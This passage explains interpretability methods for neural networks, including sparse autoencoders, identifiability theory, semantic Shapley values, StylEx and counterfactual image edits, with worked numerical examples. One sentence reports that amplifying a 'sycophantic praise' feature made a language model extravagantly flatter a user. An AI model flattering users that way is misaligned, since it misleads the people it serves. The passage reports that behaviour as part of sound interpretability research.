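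The reason for using more features than activations is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents concepts as directions and can fit in more directions than it has activations if few concepts occur at once. Suppose a layer has two activations but represents three properties, "red", "large" and "striped", by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A red image that is neither large nor striped gives the activations (1, 0). The dot products of these activations with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative values with zero leaves only "red".

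For an image that is large and striped, the directions add up to (−1, 0). The same calculation gives 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the right properties are recovered at half strength. If all three properties are present, the directions cancel to (0, 0), which is also the result for an image with none of them. Recovery becomes less reliable as more properties occur together.

A beta-VAE gives every image a value on each of a small number of dimensions, which suits properties that all the images have to some degree, such as brightness. A sparse autoencoder expands the activations into a much longer list of values, most of which are zero for any given input, so it suits properties that are usually absent. Templeton and colleagues describe their method as part of research on disentanglement, since both try to isolate factors of variation. They point out that disentanglement researchers generally assume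 there are no more factors than dimensions, whereas they assume there are more.

Three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, were trained on the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or part of a word). One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Fixing a feature for sycophantic praise at five times its maximum activation made the model extravagantly praise a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses".

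In a sample of ten million tokens, 2% of the features in the smallest set were never active, compared with 65% in the largest, which left the largest set with about 12 million active features. The reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues believed their features were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set, and that finding every feature in every layer would take more computing power than training the model. They also had no direct measure of success, because reconstruction and sparsity are only proxies for whether people can understand the features.

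### Tests with known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested sparse autoencoders on sentences whose concepts they knew. They used two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A hand-written grammar generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
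- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

The researchers made concepts correlated by sampling certain combinations more often, mainly positive sentences about science. They varied this correlation from 0 to 1 in the autoencoders' training data and kept the language models fixed. The concepts were uncorrelated in the test sentences.

Researchers compared several kinds of sparse autoencoder. Top-K keeps a fixed number of the largest features and sets the rest to zero. A sparse shift autoencoder trains on the difference between the activations for two sentences, so its features represent changes. For comparison, they also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to detect a concept in the activations.

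Probes identified the concepts best up to a correlation of 0.9, usually by a wide margin. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend using labels when the concepts are known in advance. Templeton and colleagues had found features easier to interpret and steer with than directions from labelled examples in a few cases, but they computed those directions from only a handful of examples, so the two findings are compatible.

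By the DCI scores, most features of the sparse autoencoders responded to only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the features almost perfectly. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features. Most types of autoencoder needed about ten features to detect a concept nearly as well as they could with more, and the basic type described above was still improving at 50. An explanation that lists only the strongest feature for "science" could therefore understate the concept's influence.

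These scores are based on correlations. To test whether the features also control concepts separately, Mueller and colleagues steered the models by setting a feature to a chosen value while the model was running. They set the feature most correlated with a concept to five times its maximum, then used probes on the final layer to measure how every concept changed. They added the autoencoder's original reconstruction error back to the activations so that only the steering could cause a change.

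Selectivity is the size of the change in the intended concept divided by the summed sizes of the changes in the others. The averages were:

| Type | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

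At a selectivity of 0.5, the side effects add up to twice the intended effect. For "positive", they are spread over the eight values of voice, tense and domain, so each averages a quarter of the intended effect. Steering pushed the intended concept in the right direction but also changed several others. A higher correlation in the training data did not consistently make these side effects worse, so correlation alone cannot explain them.

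A feature that detects a concept in the input may differ from one that controls it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen for their influence on the final layer. These features had larger effects but were generally slightly less selective.

Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so their combined effect is predictable even though each feature also changes properties it isn't named for. This lack of selectivity is the more serious problem for explanations. If changing a "positive sentiment" feature also makes a text more scientific, a classifier of scientific texts may respond to the feature without using sentiment.

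The study showed that such side effects can occur even when separation scores are good and the conditions are simple. It covered only four categorical concepts in artificial sentences and two small models, so it cannot show how common the side effects are in larger models or image classifiers.

### What sparsity and independence can identify

Training the same sparse autoencoder from a different random start can produce very different features. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) study when the activations determine the concepts. They describe sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis (ICA) by the same statistical model, which consists of the distribution of the hidden concepts and the mixing that turns those concepts into activations.

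Their main theorem is that an invertible change of the concept coordinates, such as a rotation, can remain undetected only if the new concepts still meet the assumptions about concepts and the new mixing still meets the assumptions about mixing. So to prove that a model is identifiable, it is enough to show that only harmless changes, such as reordering the concepts, meet both sets of assumptions. The theorem also covers some models in which the mixing adds random noise.

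| Model | Assumptions about the concepts | Assumptions about the mixing | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ICA with bell curves | Independent, each with variance 1 | Linear and invertible | Any rotation or reflection |
| Linear ICA without them | The same, but at most one bell curve | Linear and invertible | Order and sign |
| Strict dictionary learning | At most $s$ active at once, and every such combination possible | Linear, and any $2s$ of the directions linearly independent | Order and scale |
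| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | At most $s$ active at once | Linear | No general guarantee |

Sparsity can thus replace the assumption of statistical independence. In strict dictionary learning (the classical method behind sparse autoencoders), "red" and "large" may be correlated as long as every permitted combination can occur. The condition on the directions ensures that no two sparse sets of concepts produce the same activations. Any two of the three directions in the earlier example are linearly independent, so the condition holds if only one property is active at a time.

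The activations no longer uniquely identify the active concepts if two can be active at once. The theorem allows negative values, so the activations (−1, 0) could mean "large" and "striped" at strength 1, or "red" at strength −1. For unique identification, the number of concepts active at once can be at most half the number of activations in the layer, because a layer cannot have more linearly independent directions than activations.

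Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce the condition on the directions. Squires and Ravikumar note that one can check a trained autoencoder for identifiability afterwards. But their theorems assume that the model reproduces the distribution of activations exactly, and the features from Claude 3 Sonnet left part of the variance unexplained. They acknowledge that it is still an open problem to establish what the data determine when the model fits only approximately.

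### Local factors without a decoder

ICA usually assumes that one invertible function connects all the data to the factors. Many trained encoders are not invertible, because different images can have the same code. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) replaces this function with a description of the space around one data point. The method needs the probability density of the data and a metric, which is a rule for measuring distances. An encoder can supply the metric, which then measures a small change to an image by how much the code changes.

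The method treats the shortest paths leading away from the chosen point as possible factors. If the factors are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum with one term per factor, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. The algorithm therefore searches for perpendicular directions that make these derivatives zero at that point. On a curved space, the calculation needs a correction, and the result is called the "disentanglement tensor."

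$$\mathcal{D} = \nabla^2\log\rho - \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{Ric}$$

where $\nabla^2\log\rho$ contains the second derivatives of the log-density relative to the metric, and Ric is the Ricci curvature, a measure of how the space bends.

In a flat space the curvature is zero. Suppose hue and brightness are independent and follow bell curves with variances of 1 and 0.25. The second derivatives of the log-density are −1 for hue and −4 for brightness, and the mixed derivative is 0. For the earlier code made of their sum and difference, the mixed derivative is 1.5, so the method rejects it. If both variances were 1, the mixed derivative would be 0 for every rotation, and the method could not tell the rotations apart. The impossibility theorem for unlabelled data therefore still applies. The metric is an extra assumption, and a different encoder could lead to different factors.

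Cunningham tested the method on artificial data with 32 or 36 known factors in four kinds of space, each described in two coordinate systems. The recovered factors had an average correlation of 1.00 with the true ones in all eight cases. The average correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.99 for a standard linear ICA method, depending on the coordinates, and from 0.35 to 0.90 for a nonlinear one. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because the data came from the model it assumes and it received the correct metric and density. Recovery failed when samples lay too far from the chosen point or when the values on the diagonal of $\mathcal{D}$ were nearly equal.

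The method currently takes too much computation to apply to typical trained encoders, since it requires third derivatives of the encoder and a formula for the density of the data. It also finds directions separately at each point, so a direction named "brightness" for one image may not mean the same thing for another. For now it is a theory of what separate factors could mean without a decoder, and the experiments do not test it on a real image classifier.

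### When to translate a trained model

Translation is most useful when the model is too complex for a small new code to capture what it relies on. It also helps answer questions about the model's internal processing, such as whether a digit classifier still carries colour information in its last layers.

The choice of method then depends on what the analyst knows. Probes are the best way to detect concepts for which the analyst has labelled examples. Pairs of examples that share a concept are enough to train an invertible translation, which also lets the analyst change a concept and observe the prediction. Sparse autoencoders are better for discovering concepts that nobody thought to label, but the analyst still has to name their features and should check what else changes when a feature changes.

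Training a new encoder is the better choice, and often the only one, when the classifier's owner provides predictions but not activations. A new encoder also makes several classifiers easier to compare, because the same dimensions for hue, brightness and size work for all of them, whereas each classifier's activations need a separate translation into named dimensions. For simple images with a few continuous factors, a new encoder trained with some labels or pairs also produces a much shorter list of dimensions than a sparse autoencoder with thousands of features.

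## Attributing an existing model's prediction to the dimensions

An analyst can change some of the values in a code whose dimensions have names, decode the result into an image and observe how an existing model's prediction changes. This works for any model that accepts images, including a hand-written rule, because it requires only the model's outputs. Dividing the total change among dimensions that act together is harder.

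### Semantic Shapley values

The method of de Mijolla and colleagues calculates what the model would predict on average if one knew only some of an image's latent dimensions. In each spliced code, a set $S$ of known dimensions keeps the values of the image $x$ that needs explaining, and the other dimensions take the values of a randomly drawn image $x'$. Averaging the model's outputs on the decoded images over many $x'$ gives the value function

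$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[f_y\Big(g\big(z_S(x),\, z_{\bar S}(x')\big)\Big)\right]$$

where $f_y$ is the model's probability for class $y$, $g$ is the decoder, $z$ is the code and $\bar S$ contains the dimensions outside $S$. The semantic Shapley value of dimension $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ dimensions. The bracket is the change in the average prediction when dimension $i$ joins the known ones. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the dimensions in $S$ come before $i$.

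Suppose a code has dimensions for hue, brightness and size, and the model's average prediction is 0.30. Knowing the hue of a particular shape raises the average to 0.50, knowing its brightness raises it to 0.40, and knowing both raises it to 0.80. Knowing its size never changes anything. The three dimensions can join in six orders:

| Order | Hue adds | Brightness adds | Size adds |
|---|---|---|---|
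| Hue before brightness (three orders) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brightness before hue (three orders) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

The credits add up to 0.50, which is the rise from 0.30 to 0.80. Hue alone adds 0.20 and brightness alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are known, and the rule divides it equally between them.

The Shapley rule is the only rule with all four properties listed in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025). The credits add up to the total change. A dimension that never changes the value gets no credit, and dimensions with identical contributions get equal credit. If one value function is the sum of two others, each dimension's credit is the sum of its credits under those two. These properties are a good reason to prefer the rule, but they concern only how the credit is divided, so they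 hold even when the dimensions are badly chosen.

Calculating the credits exactly requires the value of every possible set of dimensions. There are 8 sets for three dimensions and 1,024 for ten, but the 12,288 numbers in a small colour image give far too many sets to evaluate. Even with a short code, each value is an average over many spliced images, so de Mijolla and colleagues estimate the credits from random samples. They use 10,000 samples per credit for shapes and digits and 5,000 for faces. If the sampled changes in the prediction have a standard deviation of 0.3, 10,000 samples give a standard error of 0.003.

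To describe the model as a whole, they average the credits for the true class's probability over labelled images. These global credits add up to the average probability of the true class minus the average probability when images and labels are paired at random. If those averages are 0.80 and 0.50, the credits add up to 0.30.

Positive and negative credits can cancel in this average. For example, suppose a model relies on hue even though hue is unrelated to the true class. Hue then raises the true class's probability for some images and lowers it for others, so its global credit will be close to zero. Also averaging the absolute values of the credits helps to find unwanted influences like this.

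### Tests on shapes, digits and faces

The dSprites test, in which the global credits correctly went to vertical position and size, also shows what a negative credit means for a single image. The rule assigns classes by counting white pixels in the top half of the image. One shape had the maximum size but lay entirely in the bottom half, so the rule put it in the lowest class. Vertical position received most of the credit, and size received a negative credit because a large shape would normally belong to a higher class.

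The code for this test came from a β-TCVAE that was already publicly available. Before computing credits, de Mijolla and colleagues rotated the code's axes so that two dimensions followed horizontal and vertical position. They could do this because they knew the factors. The test is evidence that the calculation gives the right answer on the right axes, but not that unsupervised training will find those axes.

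For handwritten digits, the rule being explained checked whether a digit contains a closed hole. The global credit went mainly to the dimension for the digit's identity, which makes sense because 0, 6, 8 and 9 almost always have a hole and 1, 3, 5 and 7 almost never do. Writing style also received credit, since people write 4 with an open or closed top. So did stroke thickness, since a thick stroke can fill a hole.

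These results look right, but entanglement in this code could produce the same credits. Stroke thickness shared a dimension with the size of the hole, so that dimension would get credit even if thickness alone made no difference. The style dimension mixed 7s with 9s, and only a 9 has a hole, so some of the credit for style may be due to the digit's identity.

The test on photographs used a classifier that predicts whether annotators labelled a face in CelebA as attractive. Its accuracy was 78.7%, with the two labels about equally common. De Mijolla and colleagues used an image-to-image translation network instead of a short code, so that they could edit labelled attributes of a face directly. Gender had the largest influence on the classifier, and age, eyeglasses and blond hair also mattered. In the data, women were more than twice as likely as men to be labelled attractive.

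The classifier rated one young man not attractive. His gender received positive credit for that prediction, and his youth received negative credit. Editing his apparent age barely changed the picture to the human eye but clearly changed the classifier's output. The researchers confirmed this by running the classifier on each edited image, so the credit was not a mistake in the Shapley calculation.

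They also included a dimension called "unlabelled" for everything the labelled attributes do not cover. To vary it, they took other faces from the data and gave them the labelled attributes of the face being explained. For a man whom the classifier rated attractive, this dimension received a large part of the credit. Such an explanation shows the user how much the named attributes leave unexplained, but not what the classifier responded to.

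As a check, they explained another classifier that predicts whether the mouth is slightly open. Most of the credit went to the attribute "mouth slightly open". This is the easiest case, because the list of attributes included the label the classifier had learned.

### Credit on rotated axes

The digit code shows that entangled dimensions can distort the credits. The distortion is easiest to calculate for a rotated code, which unsupervised training can produce because unlabelled images do not determine the axes. Suppose hue $h$ and brightness $b$ are independent with mean 0, and a model outputs only the brightness. The code consists of the sum and difference from the earlier examples, $u = (h+b)/\sqrt 2$ and $w = (h-b)/\sqrt 2$.

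In terms of this code, the model computes $b = (u-w)/\sqrt 2$. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that, for a linear model, each input's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. So $u$ gets a credit of $u/\sqrt 2 = (b+h)/2$, and $w$ gets a credit of $-w/\sqrt 2 = (b-h)/2$.

| Hue | Brightness | Model output | Credit to $u$ | Credit to $w$ |
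|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

On the correct axes, brightness would receive all the credit in every row and hue none. On the rotated axes, recolouring a shape changes its explanation even though the model's output stays the same. In the last row, the output equals the average, but the explanation contains two opposing influences.

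Averaging over many images does not help. If hue and brightness each follow a standard normal distribution, the average size of the credit is 0.56 for both $u$ and $w$, so they look equally important. On the correct axes, the averages would be 0.80 for brightness and 0 for hue.

Even a 5-degree rotation of the axes can make an attribution misleading. For a shape with a hue of 2 and a brightness of 1, the output is 1, and the attribution assigns 0.18 of it to the dimension that mostly follows hue. A user who asked whether hue had influenced the prediction would get the wrong answer, even though the code would look nearly disentangled in a traversal.

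Rescaling a dimension, by contrast, does not change its credit. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) treats this as a requirement for attribution methods. Temperature, for example, should get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) proves that, for a version of the Shapley value that divides up the variance of the output, any reversible transformation of a single input leaves the credits unchanged. The same is true of semantic Shapley values, because splicing exchanges whole values regardless of their scale. A dimension that records brightness on a scrambled scale therefore still gets the right amount of credit, even though it is hard to name.

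If an analyst suspects that two dimensions are rotated but cannot correct them, it is safest to treat them as a single player in the Shapley calculation. In the example, the pair $(u, w)$ then receives the correct credit of $b$ for every shape. The explanation can attribute the prediction to hue and brightness together, but not to brightness alone.

### Decoder error and spliced codes that match no real image

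Splicing also assumes that the decoder can turn any combination of values into a suitable image. Even without splicing, the decoder can lose details that matter to the model. If the model gives the original image a score of 0.90 and the rebuilt one 0.80, the credits account for the 0.80, and no dimension is credited with the 0.10 difference.

Some representations avoid this loss because they have an exact inverse. One is the Fourier transform, which De Mijolla and colleagues also used. It rewrites an image as a sum of waves, with low frequencies capturing broad shapes and high frequencies capturing fine textures. On small photographs, a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause errors) relied on low frequencies, while an ordinary classifier was also sensitive to high ones. For larger photographs, De Mijolla and colleagues combined 224 by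 224 frequencies into 25 groups to keep the calculation manageable. The transform preserves all the pixel information, but the names of its dimensions are imprecise, because "high frequency" could refer to fur, fabric or camera noise.

Spliced codes can also describe images that never occur. If nearly all large shapes in a collection are red, splicing will often combine a large size with a blue hue taken from another image. The decoder and the classifier were trained on few such shapes, so both may behave in ways that do not matter for real images.

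One can avoid these combinations by averaging only over images that share the known values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls this the observational version, as opposed to the interventional version that corresponds to splicing. Suppose that a model outputs the size of a shape and ignores its colour, and that size and redness follow the standard bell curve with a correlation of 0.9. For a shape with both values equal to 1, the two versions give:

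| | Known: redness | Known: size | Credit to redness | Credit to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Observational | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The observational version gives redness almost half the credit because redness helps predict size, even though the model does not use redness. The interventional version is better for explaining what a model responds to, but the analyst has to check the spliced images, for example by looking at a sample of them.

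Another option is to stay close to the original image. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) describes a variant of LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around one input. The variant samples codes near the image's code, uses trained annotators to read off user-chosen attributes, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from these attributes. Each sample $z$ has the weight $\exp(-\|z-z_0\|^2/\sigma^2)$, where $z_0$ is the code of the original image. With $\sigma = 1$, the weight is 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.02 at distance 2. Nearby codes are more likely to decode to realistic images, but the linear model describes only small changes. If the classifier is equally confident about every image in the neighbourhood, all the attributes appear unimportant.

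### Learning the dimensions that affect the prediction

Semantic Shapley values require a code that exists beforehand. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, use the classifier to train the code. They divide the latent dimensions into a group $\alpha$, which should affect the classifier's output $Y$, and a group $r$ for everything else needed to draw the image. Training looks for the decoder $g$ that maximises

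$$I(\alpha;Y) + \lambda\, D\Big(p\big(g(\alpha,r)\big),\; p(x)\Big).$$

The mutual information $I(\alpha;Y)$ is 0.53 bits if $\alpha$ is equally likely to produce a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 for the positive class, and zero if $\alpha$ makes no difference to the prediction. $D$ measures how closely the generated images match the distribution of real ones, and for image data it takes the form of the variational autoencoder's evidence lower bound. Without this term, the decoder could learn patterns that change the classifier's output but never occur in the data.

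Training needs the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the image, so it is unsuitable for a model that only returns predictions. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues choose the number of dimensions as follows:

1. Train with only $r$, adding dimensions until the match with the data stops improving.
2. Convert one dimension from $r$ to $\alpha$, and raise $\lambda$ until the match is about as good as before.
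3. Repeat step 2 until the mutual information stops rising.

For a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, this led to one dimension in $\alpha$ and seven in $r$. Changing $\alpha$ opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits and changed the prediction. Changing the dimensions in $r$ altered the slant or thickness of the strokes without affecting the prediction, a difference from $\alpha$ that a heat map could not show.

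They also tested a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, with two dimensions in $\alpha$ and four in $r$. When they replaced a single dimension in every image with a random value, accuracy fell substantially for the dimensions in $\alpha$ and hardly at all for those in $r$. They also reported accuracy on rebuilt but otherwise unchanged images, which separates the effect of a dimension from that of the decoder.

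This approach can determine the axes when unlabelled images cannot. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, a linear decoder and data that form a round cloud, a single dimension in $\alpha$ aligns exactly with the direction in which the classifier's output changes. If the classifier depends only on brightness, the dimension would therefore follow brightness.

But that direction may not match a property people can name. If the output depends on 0.6 × hue + 0.8 × brightness, $\alpha$ will follow this combination. Changing $\alpha$ then shows everything the classifier uses, but the user has to work out that it combines two properties. Adding a second dimension does not always separate them. For a classifier that accepts an image only if two conditions hold, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that with a small $\lambda$ both dimensions pointed in nearly the same direction,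 towards the images that meet both conditions, and that a larger $\lambda$ pushed them apart.

### StylEx

StylEx, which *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced, also trains a generator for one particular classifier but looks for many separate attributes. It is based on StyleGAN2, an image generator with thousands of internal values called style coordinates. Earlier research had found that single coordinates often control single visual properties. However, an ordinary generator may fail to draw the details that a classifier depends on, so StylEx makes three changes to the training:

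- An encoder learns to turn real images into codes, so that the method can explain any image.
- The generator receives the classifier's output for the original image as an extra input.
- A penalty applies when the classifier's output for the rebuilt image differs from its output for the original.

A procedure called AttFind then looks for coordinates that raise the score of a chosen class:

1. Take images that the classifier assigns to another class. Move each coordinate up and down in each image, and record how the class's score changes.
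2. Average the changes over the images. Discard any coordinate that raises the score in both directions.
3. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise.
4. Set aside the images in which this change had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

Setting images aside in step 4 helps the procedure find different attributes, including some that matter only for a minority of images.

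To test whether the attributes influence the classifier, the researchers changed up to ten of them in 1,000 images and counted how often the predicted class flipped:

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
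| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinal images. Without it, the classifier labeled every generated retina healthy, an extreme case of decoder error, so no change to a coordinate could explain a diagnosis. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes was seldom enough to flip the classifier's prediction. Changing 40 flipped it for 94% of the images.

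A high flip rate shows that the attributes can change the prediction, but not that people can understand them. In a separate test, participants watched animations of two attributes, then identified which attribute a new animation showed. They were correct in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the classifier. Other participants described single attributes in up to four words. For the attribute with the most influence on perceived age, every participant used the word "glasses".

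This fit requires a new generator for every classifier. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) lists the amount of computation as a main drawback, along with the need for people to name the attributes by hand. Two classifiers explained this way also have different sets of attributes, which makes them hard to compare.

### Single changes and combined changes

StylEx produces counterfactuals, which are edited images that show what would have changed the output. Unlike Shapley credit, a counterfactual starts from the complete image and changes part of it. In the example with hue and brightness, replacing the hue lowers the average prediction from 0.80 to 0.40, and replacing the brightness lowers it to 0.50. The drops of 0.40 and 0.30 add up to more than the total rise of 0.50 because each includes the whole contribution that depends on both properties.

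Changing one property at a time can also miss an influence entirely. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for shapes that are bright or large and 0 for all others, and that half of the shapes are bright and, independently, half are large. For a shape that is both, changing either property alone leaves the output at 1, so neither appears to matter. The Shapley rule credits each property with 0.125, and together these credits account for the rise of 0.25 from the average output of 0.75 to 1.

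StylEx can find combined effects by adding attributes one at a time, choosing at each step the one that moves the score most, until the predicted class changes. In one picture of a sick leaf, three edits had small effects separately but together turned the prediction to healthy. The search can still go wrong when no single edit has an effect, as with the bright, large shape, because its first choice is then arbitrary. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) also edits attributes both singly and together, but it uses a text-to-image model instead of a generator trained for the classifier.

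The order of the changes also matters if the code is somewhat entangled. *VAE-CE* (Poels and Menkovski, 2021) explains why an image belongs to one class and not another by turning it step by step into a typical member of the other class. Each step should change one concept, such as a single line in a drawing. One auxiliary network estimates whether a step changes only one concept, another estimates whether the image looks real, and the method chooses the sequence with the lowest total penalty.

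On artificial drawings with known lines, VAE-CE's average mismatch with the correct sequence was 19.92, compared with 25.38 for the best competing method. When the same code changed in all its dimensions at once, the mismatch rose to 28.96, the worst result of any model tested, so a good code was not enough without a careful choice of steps. On handwritten digits, the changes were noisier. The number of possible steps grows quickly, from 6,305 for eight dimensions to about 3.5 billion for twenty. VAE-CE cannot explain a model already in use because the code is part of the classifier it explains, although the search for a sequence could work with another model's predictions.

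Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention*, compress the activations of an existing classifier's last hidden layer into a code of zeros and ones. They flip values in the code until the predicted class changes, then generate a picture from the changed code. For the attractiveness label in CelebA, the pictures classified as attractive looked like young women and the others like older men. This agrees with the credit that de Mijolla and colleagues found for gender and age, although both results come from the same biased data set. The pictures change in several respects at once, so they cannot show how much gender mattered compared with age.

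### Methods from 2026

A recent method tries to combine separate attributes with low cost. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that serves as a basis for many classifiers. They keep it fixed and train a decoder that draws images from its embeddings, which are the lists of numbers it computes for an image. A dictionary supplies directions in the space of embeddings, obtained from labels, from the directions of greatest variance or from a sparse autoencoder. An edit adds a multiple of one direction to the embedding:

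$$z' = z + \delta_k v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the direction and $\delta_k$ the size of the change. The method limits the change to the range seen in the data, so that the decoder does not have to draw impossible images.

The separate directions are meant to avoid changing correlated attributes together, which can happen with faster methods that follow a single direction per classifier. In CelebA, for example, blond hair goes together with being female and wearing heavy makeup, so moving a face straight across the boundary of a blond-hair classifier tends to change all three. Separate edits show which of these changes is enough to alter the prediction. Bender and colleagues report that their method is up to 2,000 times faster than the best earlier methods because it needs no gradients.

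They also rank the directions by how often an edit flips the actual classifier's decision. In their main example, the classifier distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars. The dictionary feature with the strongest activations was "trains", which fits both classes and so doesn't explain the decision. The ranking instead identified railway tracks, with 40 flips, and graffiti, whose influence earlier research had already found.

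The edited images also showed that some of the dictionary's automatic names were wrong. The dimension named "bin" changed the body of the car, and "tracks" referred to a central view down a receding track, not to rails anywhere in the picture. Retraining the classifier to rely less on this view raised its average accuracy across combinations of class and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. This removed about a fifth of the errors and is good evidence that the classifier had been using the view.

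Bender and colleagues count a flip only if they can show that the edit changed the intended feature. This excludes cases where the decoder ignored the edit, but not cases where other features changed too. To detect those, one can encode the edited image again and check whether the other features kept their values. This check is worthwhile because, in Mueller and colleagues' experiments with sparse autoencoders, steering one feature also changed several other concepts.

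Some methods leave out the classifier. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) edits medical images using learned, disentangled codes that represent how two groups of images differ, and takes 0.25 seconds per image. Its edits can serve as test images for any classifier. But they reflect differences in the data, and a classifier may use only some of those differences, so anyone using the edits must run the classifier on each edited image before calling the edit an explanation.

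### What the changes can establish about causes

Changing a dimension and observing a different output is an experiment that supports a causal claim about the model. If the decoder changed only the brightness and the prediction changed, then brightness affected the prediction. In practice, the experiment shows the effect of the whole edit, so if an edit called "age" also adds glasses, the result cannot show which change affected the prediction.

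O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information measures causal influence in their method only because their model treats the latent dimensions as independent causes of the image. Mutual information is generally a measure of correlation, so if the dimensions are correlated, or if one property influences another, the causal interpretation is no longer justified.

A property that receives zero credit can also affect the output indirectly, by influencing another property. Heating metal makes it glow, so a classifier that responds only to colour would give a different output if someone heated the metal. Splicing changes the temperature but keeps the colour, so temperature receives no credit. A causal variant, the do-Shapley value, sets the temperature and lets the colour change with it, so temperature would receive some of the credit. Splicing is the right choice for finding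 which properties the classifier responds to directly. The causal variant is better suited to finding how the output would change if someone changed a property in the world, but it requires knowing how the properties influence one another.

*Explaining in Style* stresses that its image edits change the classifier's output and not necessarily the true label, since the classifier may have learned a bias from its training data. For example, adding glasses to a face shifts the classifier's output towards an older age, although the person's age is unchanged. The edits therefore can't show whether the classifier is right.

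This distinction is especially important in medicine, where an unfamiliar attribute could be a new sign of disease or an accident of how the data were collected. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) applied StylEx to classifiers that predicted characteristics such as sex, race and raised blood pressure from eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. A panel of technical, medical and social experts then discussed what might connect each attribute with the prediction. The panel identified associations that, according to the study, technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed.

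## Building a model that predicts through the dimensions

Post hoc attribution tests a finished model using a decoder that may lose details and spliced images that may never occur in practice. Anyone who can train a new model can avoid both problems by computing the prediction from the named dimensions, with a formula short enough for a person to read as the explanation.

### Reading the calculation

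Suppose an encoder gives every shape a hue and a brightness, each on a scale where 0 is the average. A logistic classifier then computes

$$\text{score} = -1 + 2\times\text{hue} + 0.5\times\text{brightness}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{score}}}$$

For a shape with hue 0.8 and brightness −0.4, the score is −1 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the probability is 0.60. Hue adds 1.6 to the score and brightness subtracts 0.2. Because both averages are 0, these contributions are also the Shapley values of the score.

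Setting hue to 0 lowers the score to −1.2 and the probability to 0.23. The contributions are additive in the score but not in the probability. For this shape, setting brightness to 0 raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.65, but only from 0.23 to 0.27 if hue is already 0. The effect of hue on the odds is easier to describe, since one more unit of hue multiplies them by $e^2$, or about 7.4, whatever the brightness.

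A person can also correct the model without a decoder or retraining. If the encoder got the brightness wrong and the true value is 0.6, entering that value changes the score to 0.9 and the probability to 0.71.

All of this depends on each dimension matching its name. The rotated code $(u, w)$ from the earlier examples gives exactly the same predictions with an equally short formula, −1 + 1.77$u$ + 1.06$w$, so high accuracy is no evidence that the model's dimensions are hue and brightness.

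### A simple classifier on a disentangled code

Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, use the labels of the prediction task to determine the axes. Their model, CLAP, separates core factors, which depend on the patient's disease (such as the shape of the heart or lungs in an X-ray), from style factors, which do not (such as the properties of the scanner). Among patients with the same labels, the core factors follow independent bell curves. The labels can therefore replace the recorded variable used in the iVAE, provided that the core factors' distributions change enough from one label to another.

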